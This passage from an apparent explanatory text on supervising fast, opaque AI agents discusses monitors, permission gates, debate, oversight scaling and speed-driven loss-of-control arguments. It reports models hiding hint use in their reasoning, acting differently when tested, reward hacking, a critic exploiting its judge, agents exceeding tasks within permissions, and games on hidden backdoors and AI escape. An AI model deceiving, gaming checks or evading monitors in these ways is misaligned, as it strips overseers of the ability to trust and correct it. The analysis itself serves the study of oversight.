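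*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives the clearest figures for the saving. Patel, Zhang and Hu estimate that annotating a graph by hand takes a researcher one to two hours. Their program uses a language model to sort and label the features, which costs about 5 cents for a heavily reduced graph of up to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with about 585. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the program found the intermediate step, such as Texas, 97 times.

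The automatic groups also scored at least as well as human ones on two tests of how easy they are to interpret. One test favours the program because it checks whether features in a group have similar descriptions, which is how the program sorts them. On the other, which uses samples of text, people and the program scored about the same. The program did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the known mechanism. Patel and colleagues tested the program on only one small model, with 2 billion parameters.

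These savings are large, but each graph explains only one token, and Ultrafast can produce 750 tokens a second, or 45,000 a minute. Labelling the graphs for one minute of output by hand would take 45,000 to 90,000 hours, or 25 to 50 working years. Labelling them automatically at 60 cents each would cost $27,000, assuming that the price for a small model and a short prompt also applied to a large model and a long one. The actual cost would probably be higher.

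Supervisors could trace only the important decisions instead of graphing every token, but they would have to know which decisions those were. Patel and colleagues tried a version of this by labelling 1,000 graphs, having a model pick the ten most interesting and reading those themselves. Two of the ten were interesting. They didn't report how many interesting graphs the model had missed among the other 990, which a supervisor looking for rare misbehaviour would want to know.

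The J-lens takes less computation because it needs only one multiplication per layer, but people can't keep up with its output either. Producing ten words from each of 25 layers at 750 tokens a second yields 187,500 words per second, which would take a person about 13 hours to read. Software has to process the output first, for example by counting words such as "fake" and "trick". Automation has therefore made explanations much easier to produce without making people much faster at judging them.

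### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

A chain of thought is much easier to read than a graph, so it would be the best guide to a model's reasons if supervisors could rely on it. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option C. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%.

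If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Suppose a model relies on an improper hint in 200 of 1,000 answers and admits it in 50 of them. Of the 950 answers without an admission, 150 still depend on the hint, or about 16%. Finding no admission in an answer therefore lowers a reviewer's estimate of the chance that it depends on the hint only from 20% to 16%. An admission, however, is strong evidence that the model used the hint.

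Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a similar failure by examining Claude's internal computation. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, producing steps that led to the suggested answer. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the internal ones.

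A chain of thought can still be useful even if it isn't completely faithful. Monitorability is how well someone can predict or check a system's behaviour from its chain of thought and other visible signs. When Claude falsely says it carried the one, its account is unfaithful, but it would hardly mislead a supervisor who wants to know whether an agent is about to delete a database.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from universities, independent institutes and several competing AI companies argue for this more modest goal in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They argue that a model has to write out its intermediate steps when a task is too long for a single forward pass, so a complicated harmful plan is likely to leave some written trace. The hint experiments don't contradict this, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything. They call monitoring a new and fragile opportunity,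 which might disappear if training makes the text less readable, if developers reward reasoning that merely looks good, or if new designs let models reason without words. They want developers to measure monitorability and consider it when deciding whether to release a model.

In September 2026, OpenAI found that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra had decreased. One finding doesn't establish a trend, and reading the chain of thought can still catch problems. But the case for relying on it rests partly on models needing to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, and that need shrinks as they do more without writing. Astra's estimated time horizon suggests that, without any chain of thought, it can solve problems that take people half an hour. If so, it doesn't have to write down plans of that difficulty.

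### When nobody can follow the product

Even if the agent's chain of thought were perfectly honest, the bank employee couldn't tell from it whether the rewritten payment software is safe, because the agent may have meant well and made a mistake. To find out, she has to understand the software itself or have some other way to test it.

This difficulty will probably grow as models become more inventive. The developer who released a feature in Go, a language they barely knew, could have asked a colleague who knew Go to review the code. But if a model's work relies on ideas that are new to everyone, no colleague will already understand it, and people will need time to learn those ideas, however quickly the model produced them.

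Some products, such as proofs written in Lean, can be easy to check even when they are hard to understand. Methods such as debate between models may also help supervisors. Software tests let supervisors check a program without understanding it, but they cover less than a proof does. If a bank's payment software passes every test on last year's invoices, the person supervising it still doesn't know how it will treat a kind of invoice the bank has never received.

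### Four combinations of speed and opacity

How much opacity matters depends on how fast the system acts. In the table, "understood" means that people can learn the system's relevant workings in the time they have.

| System | Example | What supervision allows |
|---|---|---|
| Slow and understood | A program that applies written rules to ten invoices a day | A person checks each decision and its grounds, and refuses bad ones |
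| Fast and understood | Software that blocks payments above a fixed limit | Engineers analyse it beforehand and let it run alone |
| Slow and opaque | A model that suggests one chemical a week to test | People test each suggestion before using it |
| Fast and opaque | A thousand agents that edit customer records | People set limits beforehand, automatic monitors watch, and reviewers see samples |

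Speed or opacity alone is often manageable. Nobody has to watch a payment limit, because engineers can work out what it will do in every case. A chemist can test a compound suggested by a model without knowing why the model chose it, and she can stop asking for more if the first ten are useless.

People can supervise a fast system by analyzing it beforehand if they understand it, and they can supervise an opaque system by testing each result if results arrive slowly. When a thousand poorly understood agents are editing records, people can't predict what the agents will do or inspect every edit before it takes effect. They have to rely on permissions, backups for undoing damage, and monitors that may themselves be opaque models. Good permissions can still make such a system safe enough for many jobs, because limits on what an agent can access work even if no one understands the agent.

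A system can also move from one row to another. Knight's trading software belonged in the second row until the old function was reactivated, and then it behaved like a system in the fourth. Slowing down a language model moves it only from the fourth row to the third. The response delay then does less harm, but the supervisor understands the model no better unless she uses the extra time to investigate it.

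### The comparison with employees and medicines

People already supervise things they don't understand. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) observes that human minds are often opaque to each other in Humphreys's sense, and partly opaque to themselves. A manager can't inspect an employee's brain, and the employee may have made up his reasons for a decision afterwards. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors prescribed it safely for decades before pharmacologists discovered its main mechanism in 1971.

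The comparison shows that supervision doesn't always require understanding the calculation. But people may not be able to supervise AI agents the way they supervise employees, because four things that help with employees or medicines are weaker or missing for AI agents.

The most obvious difference is how quickly AI can cause harm, which leaves people less time to notice it. A dishonest clerk might falsify twenty records in a day, and a colleague may notice by the evening. A thousand AI agents can alter 900,000 records in half an hour. A new drug may reach millions of patients, but it spreads slowly enough to give doctors some time to report side effects.

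Managers also share a psychology with the people they supervise. They know from experience that tired people make careless mistakes, and that someone who hides a document probably knows it is incriminating. They can use wages, friendship and the threat of dismissal because they know roughly how people respond to them. A language model writes like a person but may work differently inside, as it does when it adds two numbers. Some of its responses do resemble ours. Gurnee and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore a concept made the concept more active than if nobody had mentioned it, much as people told not to think of a white bear end up thinking of one. But one such resemblance doesn't help much in predicting what a model will do with access to a bank's accounts.

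A new drug usually goes through years of tests on growing numbers of people, and patients later take the same molecule. An AI model may be replaced before a trial that long could finish. OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra after about two months. Unlike a drug, an AI system can also make a trial less informative by behaving differently when it recognizes one, as employees on probation do and as Sonnet 4.5 did in the blackmail test.

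A good track record may not carry over to a new setting. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an agent running Claude that managed a vending machine in Anthropic's offices. It lost money in the first trial, but did much better there with better models and a second agent acting as its chief executive. The same system then went to the offices of *The Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. The journalists may have tried harder to trick it than Anthropic's staff did, but an experienced shopkeeper would still have been unlikely to fail so badly in a new location.

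In some ways, though, AI systems are easier to supervise than employees. A bank can run the same model on 10,000 old invoices in an afternoon, then change one detail and run them all again. It can log every action and restore an earlier version if a new one does worse. A manager can't do any of this with a clerk, or read words from the clerk's mind before he acts.

The objection therefore holds best for narrow, repetitive work in which people notice errors quickly and can undo them. A bank that has tested one fixed version of an agent on its own invoices, and caps each payment, has better evidence about the agent than it would have about a newly hired clerk. That evidence loses much of its value when the developer updates the model, or when suppliers learn which phrases get an invoice approved.

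## How slower supervisors can oversee faster systems

A bank that caps each payment an agent can make doesn't have to watch every payment or know why the agent chose it. Software enforces the cap instantly on any number of payments, so this kind of limit helps with delay, volume and opacity.

### Permissions fixed before a run

In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose writing all such limits into one specification. It lists the agents, the tools and data each may use, and the points where a run must pause for a person. Separate software checks the agents' requests and blocks anything outside the specification, so the limits don't depend on the agents' restraint. Their prototype of the main mechanisms shows that software can enforce such rules, but it doesn't show that people will write good ones.

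*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested the second part. Some participants wrote a permission policy in advance, and others approved an agent's actions step by step. Among the first 94 participants, the policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions that went beyond the task) than step-by-step approval did. Only 16 of these people wrote policies, so the true gap could be from 10 to 40 points, but the full sample gave a similar result. A bank's security engineers, who can test a policy for weeks, might do better.

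Even a careful policy can fail if it checks actions one at a time. The bank's agent may need permission to read customer records and to send email. If it emails the records to a stranger, it has used only permitted actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also found that agents can stay within their permissions and still exceed the task. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent tried another way, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. A rule about outcomes, such as "no customer data leaves the bank", would cover more ways of leaking data than a list of tools, but it is harder for software to check.

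### Holds on actions that people can't undo

People can often tell which actions would be hard to reverse, even if they can't foresee every harmful one. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The gate blocks everything on a forbidden list, lets low-risk actions through and holds the rest for a person to review. It would let an agent read a file immediately but hold a large payment to a new supplier.

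How much approvals slow an agent depends mostly on how many actions need them. An agent that takes 1,000 actions at 2 seconds each finishes in about 33 minutes. Suppose each approval takes five minutes and the agent can do nothing else while it waits. If one action in 1,000 needs approval, the job takes 38 minutes. With one in 100, it takes 83 minutes, and if every action needs approval, it takes 84 hours. A system that picks out only the few risky actions for approval therefore keeps most of the agent's speed, but it gives no protection if it misclassifies a risky action, such as deleting a backup, as routine tidying.

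A hold can also be a simple delay, after which changes take effect without approval. In the earlier example, staff needed 30 minutes to stop an agent that altered 900 customer records. If every change had stayed provisional for 45 minutes, the staff could have cancelled all 900 before they took effect. Many changes can wait at once, so the agent may still complete as many in a day. But each change, and any step that depends on it, happens 45 minutes later. The delay also doesn't help if nobody notices the problem within 45 minutes.

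When a hold requires approval, the reviewer has to know what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving a request to run a file called setup.py permits whatever code the file contains, even though the request looks routine. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared a conventional request with more informative ones. People approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests in the conventional form and 29 of 120 in the fullest form, which was designed to show the consequences.

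Most of that improvement came from giving people more facts. When they saw the same facts in a plain chronological log, they approved 39 unsafe requests, and the difference between 39 and 29 could be due to chance. Approvals of legitimate requests fell from about 92% to 86%. Better requests are clearly worth having, but people still approved one in four unsafe actions, and approval fatigue would probably raise that share over a working day.

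### How trading halts work

Stock exchanges have long used automatic holds, and the one that interrupted the flash crash of 2010 lasted only five seconds. At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in E-Mini contracts because the next trades would have pushed the price down too sharply. Selling pressure eased during the pause and buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

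The halt covered only one market, however. Many individual shares kept falling, some to a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. They could do this because they had records of every trade and rules for cancelling trades. Some actions cannot be reversed afterwards, such as sending an email that a stranger has already read.

US regulators afterwards introduced price limits for individual shares. For most large companies, trades must stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can sell below $95. If the price is stuck at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. The limit takes effect at once and causes little disruption, while the pause gives people time to investigate. An AI operator could similarly refuse unusual actions immediately, suspend an agent that keeps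 attempting them, and then call a person.

Badly chosen limits can make things worse. On 24 August 2015, US markets had nearly 1,300 automatic halts, and traders struggled to price funds whose shares had stopped trading. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if its main share index fell 5% and closed the market if it fell 7%. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before trading stopped. The rule closed the market on two of its first four trading days, and regulators suspended it.

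Markets also have a public number that moves when something goes wrong, an advantage most AI tasks lack. A bank can count an agent's payments and halt the agent when the total jumps, but it has no similar count to reveal a subtle fault that an agent writes into the payment software.

### Monitors that pass a few cases to people

If people can't detect a problem from a simple number, another model can read the agents' actions and pass suspicious ones to people. This mainly helps when there are too many actions for people to review. How well it works depends on the monitor's accuracy and on how rare harmful actions are.

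Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- **Real alerts:** 0.99 × 100 = 99
- **False alarms:** 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

When harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one, about 99% of the actions flagged by a 99% accurate monitor are harmless. People receive about 10,100 alerts, of which only one in 102 is real. At 3 minutes each, the alerts take about 505 hours to review, a full day's work for 63 people.

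| Monitor | Real alerts | False alarms | Share that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1 in 102 | 505 hours |
| Catches 99.9%, wrongly flags 1% | about 100 | 9,999 | 1 in 101 | 505 hours |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 1 in 11 | 55 hours |

Catching more of the harmful actions hardly changes the review time, but cutting false alarms to a tenth reduces it almost to a tenth. Even the first monitor is far better than none, since reading all million actions at the same pace would take 50,000 hours.

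A second monitor could check the first one's alerts. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would leave about 98 real alerts and 100 false ones, which people could review in ten hours. But two language models may well flag the same harmless action. If the second monitor dismissed only half of the false alarms, about 5,000 would remain, and people would need about 250 hours to review them.

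The company also has to decide whether actions flagged by the monitor should wait for review or go ahead. With 20 reviewers, it can clear 3,200 alerts in an eight-hour day, so the queue grows by almost 6,900 a day. Making flagged actions wait would delay thousands of harmless ones for longer and longer, but if flagged actions go ahead, people find out about the harmful ones only afterwards.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled reviewers whose attention declines as alerts accumulate, and found that sending them more doubtful cases can make a system less safe. For example, suppose there are ten harmful actions a day. If a monitor sends 50 alerts that include eight of them, and an alert reviewer recognizes 90% of those, about seven are stopped. If a stricter monitor sends 500 alerts that include all ten, but a tired reviewer recognizes only half, five are stopped. The paper did not test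 this on people, so the best number of alerts for a real team is unknown.

### Who checks the monitor

A company can't estimate the 99% in the example by sampling the actions that its monitor let through. Only one harmful action a day gets through, along with about 990,000 harmless ones, so a random sample would almost certainly miss it.

A better way to measure a monitor's catch rate is to plant harmful actions, as airports do when they add images of weapons to luggage scans. If a monitor catches all of 300 planted actions, its catch rate for that kind of action is probably above 99%, since a monitor with a lower rate would catch all 300 less than 5% of the time. But planted actions include only the kinds of harm that someone thought of, and an inventive agent may do something else.

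Using a different company's model as the monitor may help, though similarities between models reduce the benefit. A monitor that relies on an agent's chain of thought also depends on how monitorable that chain of thought is, and OpenAI found that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

A monitor that checks another monitor needs checking too, so at some point people need a check they can understand themselves. The simplest are fixed rules, such as a short program that raises an alarm at any message between agents that are supposed to be isolated. People can read such a program in full, which they can't do with a model. Fixed rules miss more problems than a model does, but people can work out in advance how they will fail.

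### Why checking can be easier than producing

All of these methods assume that a weaker supervisor can judge work it couldn't have done. Arithmetic shows how that is possible. A person looking for two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 might divide it by each prime number in turn and succeed on the 23rd. Someone given the answer, 83 × 97, can check it with one multiplication. The difference in effort grows with the size of the number. For some 600-digit numbers, nobody knows how to find the factors in a reasonable time, but a computer could check proposed factors almost instantly.

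The gap between the time it takes to do a task and the time it takes to check it seems smaller in professional work. In OpenAI's GDPval study, experts took about a quarter as long to check a model's version as to do the task themselves. This saves time, but experts still can't check work as fast as a model that finishes in under five minutes can produce it.

Checking is easiest when one piece of evidence is conclusive. A supervisor can often reject bad work quickly if someone shows her the flaw, such as an input that makes a program crash. To accept work, she needs some assurance that it has no flaws, which no single test input can provide. Proof assistants provide that assurance for certain kinds of work.

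### What a proof assistant checks

Lean, which checked many of the mathematical results described earlier, accepts a proof only if every step follows from a fixed set of rules. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. A person first has to define "even" in Lean's language, for example by calling a number even if it equals some whole number added to itself. The proof then runs as follows:

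1. Let the two even numbers be *k* + *k* and *m* + *m*.
2. Their sum is (*k* + *k*) + (*m* + *m*).
3. Rearranging gives (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*).
4. This is the number *k* + *m* added to itself, so the sum is even.

The third step relies on facts about addition already proved in Lean's library from more basic ones. A small central program called the kernel checks that each step is a legal use of a rule. It rejects the proof if one step is missing, even if the result looks plausible. This check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the steps, and no matter how many attempts failed first.

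Lean can check a proof without anyone reading the steps, so people can verify proofs that are too numerous to read or too hard to follow. They still have to trust Lean's kernel, which does the checking, and make sure the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions, which Lean can list. They also have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant, and Lean can't do that for them.

It is easy to make a mistake when stating a theorem in Lean. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem is that no three positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so if the person writing the statement forgets to require positive numbers, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample. Lean will correctly accept this as a disproof of the statement as written, even though the theorem is true.

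Reading a statement is usually much less work than reading its proof, so five physicists could check the statement of the Yang–Mills result without following a million lines of code. But a short statement may depend on long definitions, and a mistake in any of them changes its meaning.

The same method works for software. A bank could ask for a proof that its payment program never pays an invoice twice. But if the formal statement being proved identifies invoices by their numbers, a supplier who resubmits an invoice with one digit changed can still get paid twice, even though the proof is valid. For many tasks, such as giving a customer good advice, nobody knows how to write a formal statement of what the software should do.

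### Debate before a weaker judge

Scalable oversight covers methods that let weaker supervisors judge stronger systems when no such proof is available. The best-studied method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. At the bank, one model might argue that the rewritten payment software is safe. The other might reply that a particular line would make the bank pay an invoice twice if the invoice arrived at midnight. The employee can test that claim without understanding the rest of the program.

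In principle, debate between models can let a judge check very long arguments. If the models disagree about a chain of a million steps, they can halve the disputed section in each round, leaving the judge one step to check after 20 rounds. This depends on the truth being easier to defend than a lie. It can fail when an argument is so complicated that the honest model knows the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step.

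Early experiments with debate were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't see. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and software marked the genuine quotations. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question. They scored 78% with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. AI judges scored 48% alone, 54% with an adviser and 76% with a debate.

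Much of this gain may have come from the quotations, which gave judges facts they lacked. Often, though, a supervisor has the whole work in front of her and can't follow it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine kinds of task, including mathematics and logic. Judges again did better with debate than with a single adviser. But when weaker judges had the same information as the debaters, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering the question alone.

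*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain these mixed results. In its experiments, a strong model solved programming or logic problems, a critic commented on each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a company could check for both conditions before relying on a critic. One critique gave nearly all the benefit, so long debates may be unnecessary.

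People also seem to benefit modestly from debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, with participants recruited so that about half began with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. An accuracy of 57.6% is still not clearly better than chance, so debate mostly undid the effect of the false beliefs. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

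Results for the model judges were less consistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. That is a serious problem for companies hoping to replace human judges with cheap models. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreement together instead of competing. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while stronger judges did slightly worse.

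Developers could also use debate to train models, which may matter more than using it to check single answers. A model trained on a weak judge's scores can learn to get high scores without being right, which is called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's scores went up while the answers got worse. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

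The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. A 150-word limit fixed this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated flaw. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that it is too early to rank such methods for agents doing real work. Because debate takes time, it suits judging a plan or a finished program better than stopping a bank transfer that is about to go out.

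### What happens as the capability gap grows

An oversight method that works with a slightly stronger system may fail with a much stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how quickly this happens as the gap in ability grows. Language models played four games in which one side tries to defeat the other's oversight, and the paper related the results to the models' general Elo ratings. Those ratings came from a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a gap of 400 points means that the stronger side should win about 91% of the time.

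| Game | The supervisor's task | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer in a group discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The success rate for debate is close to the 50% a judge would get by guessing, so it represents almost no oversight, even though it is much higher than the rates for the other three games. Those rates fall further as the gap between supervisor and system widens.

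These estimates already allow for a chain of supervisors, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller gaps in ability between models make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. With four checks that each succeed 90% of the time, the chain succeeds only 66% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game, so adding more steps would not improve the results.

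The percentages describe these games better than they describe real supervision. The models role-played deception because they were instructed to, and another model decided whether the fictional AI had escaped. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers won more often mostly because weaker ones couldn't write a working backdoor; the stronger attackers' working backdoors were no harder to detect. The rules also gave supervisors few of the advantages that a company can arrange, such as holds and restricted permissions. The more general result is that success depends heavily on the task, so companies should look for forms of oversight in which the supervisor gains more from extra ability than the system does.

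### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for listed uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to:

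- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

This duty does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for the listed uses in August 2026, but an amendment that summer postponed it to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Even then, it will not apply to many agents. An agent that decides on loan applications would probably count as high-risk, while one that pays a bank's invoices probably would not.

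Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the article fits agents badly because it assumes that a person can understand the system's behaviour as it happens and can stop or reverse what it does. Designers must choose the trigger for an automatic kill switch in advance, which is difficult when an agent meets new situations. A person can press a stop button without a predefined trigger, but only after the response delay. Reversing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none once the agent has sent money or published a document.

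The text of Article 14 answers part of this objection. It requires effective oversight but does not require a person to watch every action, so a provider could try to comply by using permissions and holds. Keeping an agent's changes provisional for an hour would create the safe state that the law assumes. But the provider would have to accept a slower system, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that oversight can be so burdensome that it defeats the purpose of using an agent.

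Their criticism of how the Act divides responsibility is harder to answer. The provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, the company that uses the system. The deployer must appoint competent overseers with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks arise. But as Gardhouse and colleagues read it, the Act doesn't clearly require the deployer to implement the provider's measures. A bank might therefore buy a lending agent with a well-designed approval gate and leave the gate switched off.

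## The argument from speed to loss of human control

Much of human control depends on people noticing a mistake, arguing about it and changing course. For example, a bank that lets an AI agent make loans without human approval can start requiring approval after the first run of bad loans. Some researchers expect AI to make events move too fast for society as a whole to correct its mistakes this way, and think this could threaten human survival.

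### Four premises and four kinds of speed

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart (2024) set out the reasoning in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The argument has four premises:

1. Advancing AI may bring very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
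2. Faster changes leave people less control, because people need time to choose well.
3. Important events could become so fast that people play almost no part in them.
4. If people are not continually involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

AI Impacts compares the problem to stopping a car. A driver who is travelling at 30 metres per second and takes 1.5 seconds to react will cover 45 metres before touching the brake, however good the brakes are.

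The premises leave open what exactly is fast, and the argument comes in four versions:

- **Fast systems:** AI systems act much faster than the people they replace.
- **Fast development:** New AI systems arrive much faster than earlier technologies of similar importance did.
- **Fast invention:** AI systems produce other technologies, such as weapons, much faster than people did.
- **Fast social change:** New technology changes society much faster than it used to.

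Fast systems and fast development need different remedies. Holding an agent's changes for 45 minutes gives staff time to catch a fast system's mistakes, but it doesn't slow development, and the company may still replace the agent before anyone has finished testing it. The EU postponed its oversight rules for uses such as lending by 16 months. If OpenAI keeps replacing models as quickly as it replaced GPT-6 Astra, it will release eight successors in that time.

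Fast development also leaves less time to act on warnings. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote in 2021 that if highly capable agents follow soon after the first serious incidents, researchers and policymakers will have little time to apply the lessons of those incidents.

Either kind of speed can exist without the other. If AI development stopped tomorrow, existing agents would still act faster than their supervisors. An agent that worked at human pace could also be hard to supervise if a much more capable one replaced it every month.

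### Bottlenecks outside the computer

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will change society rapidly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy, which they expect to be limited by how fast people and organisations can change. They cite electricity as one precedent. Factories gained little by replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and working methods around electric power. Similarly, a hospital that adopts AI has to retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and satisfy regulators, and a faster model does little to speed this up.

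This is a good objection to predictions of fast social change. It also applies to predictions of fast invention when someone has to build and test the result, because the slow steps limit the speed of the whole process (Amdahl's law).

Institutional caution works less well against fast systems. A company that already handles its payments by computer can connect an agent without rebuilding anything, and the agent then works at its own speed. Attackers don't wait for institutions, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Even if a hospital's caution protects its patients from a bad medical model, somebody else's agents can still attack its computers.

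Narayanan makes an exception for AI systems that improve themselves, so his case for slow change depends partly on whether AI can speed up AI research.

### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave an example of how AI progress could accelerate even as new ideas become harder to find. Suppose an AI that does research writes three papers in three months, and the results let the same hardware run two copies of it. If doubling the number of copies again takes four papers, the two copies can write them in two months, and progress speeds up. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress slows down. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling must take less than twice as much work as the one before.

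Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this idea into a condition that researchers can try to measure. They ask what happens when AI algorithms become 1% more efficient, meaning that they need less computation to reach the same ability:

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI ability × effect of AI ability on research) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The direct effect is how much easier or harder existing discoveries make it to find new ones. The part in brackets is the feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. If the total is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even if developers add no people or chips. In traditional industries, which have only the direct effect, the total is well below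 1.

Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculated that AI research would pass the threshold if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

On the logarithmic scale that suits such growth rates, 9% is about 0.6 of the way to 15%. Each improvement in AI would then lead to a further improvement 0.6 times as large, which leads to one 0.36 times as large, and so on:

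1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

Under these figures, feedback eventually makes an initial improvement two and a half times as large, but the process doesn't run away.

This calculation also helps in interpreting METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reported seven weeks later that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considered that figure very uncertain. A loop that returns half of each improvement is enough to double the pace in the long run, since 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. A doubling therefore suggests that the feedback is strong, but doesn't establish that AI research has crossed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues had already noted that the feedback was growing and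 might become self-sustaining soon.

It is also unclear how much progress has sped up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the tests, and fall to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the alarmed view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. By what he calls a naive extrapolation, AI may be less than a year from fully improving itself, though he adds that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

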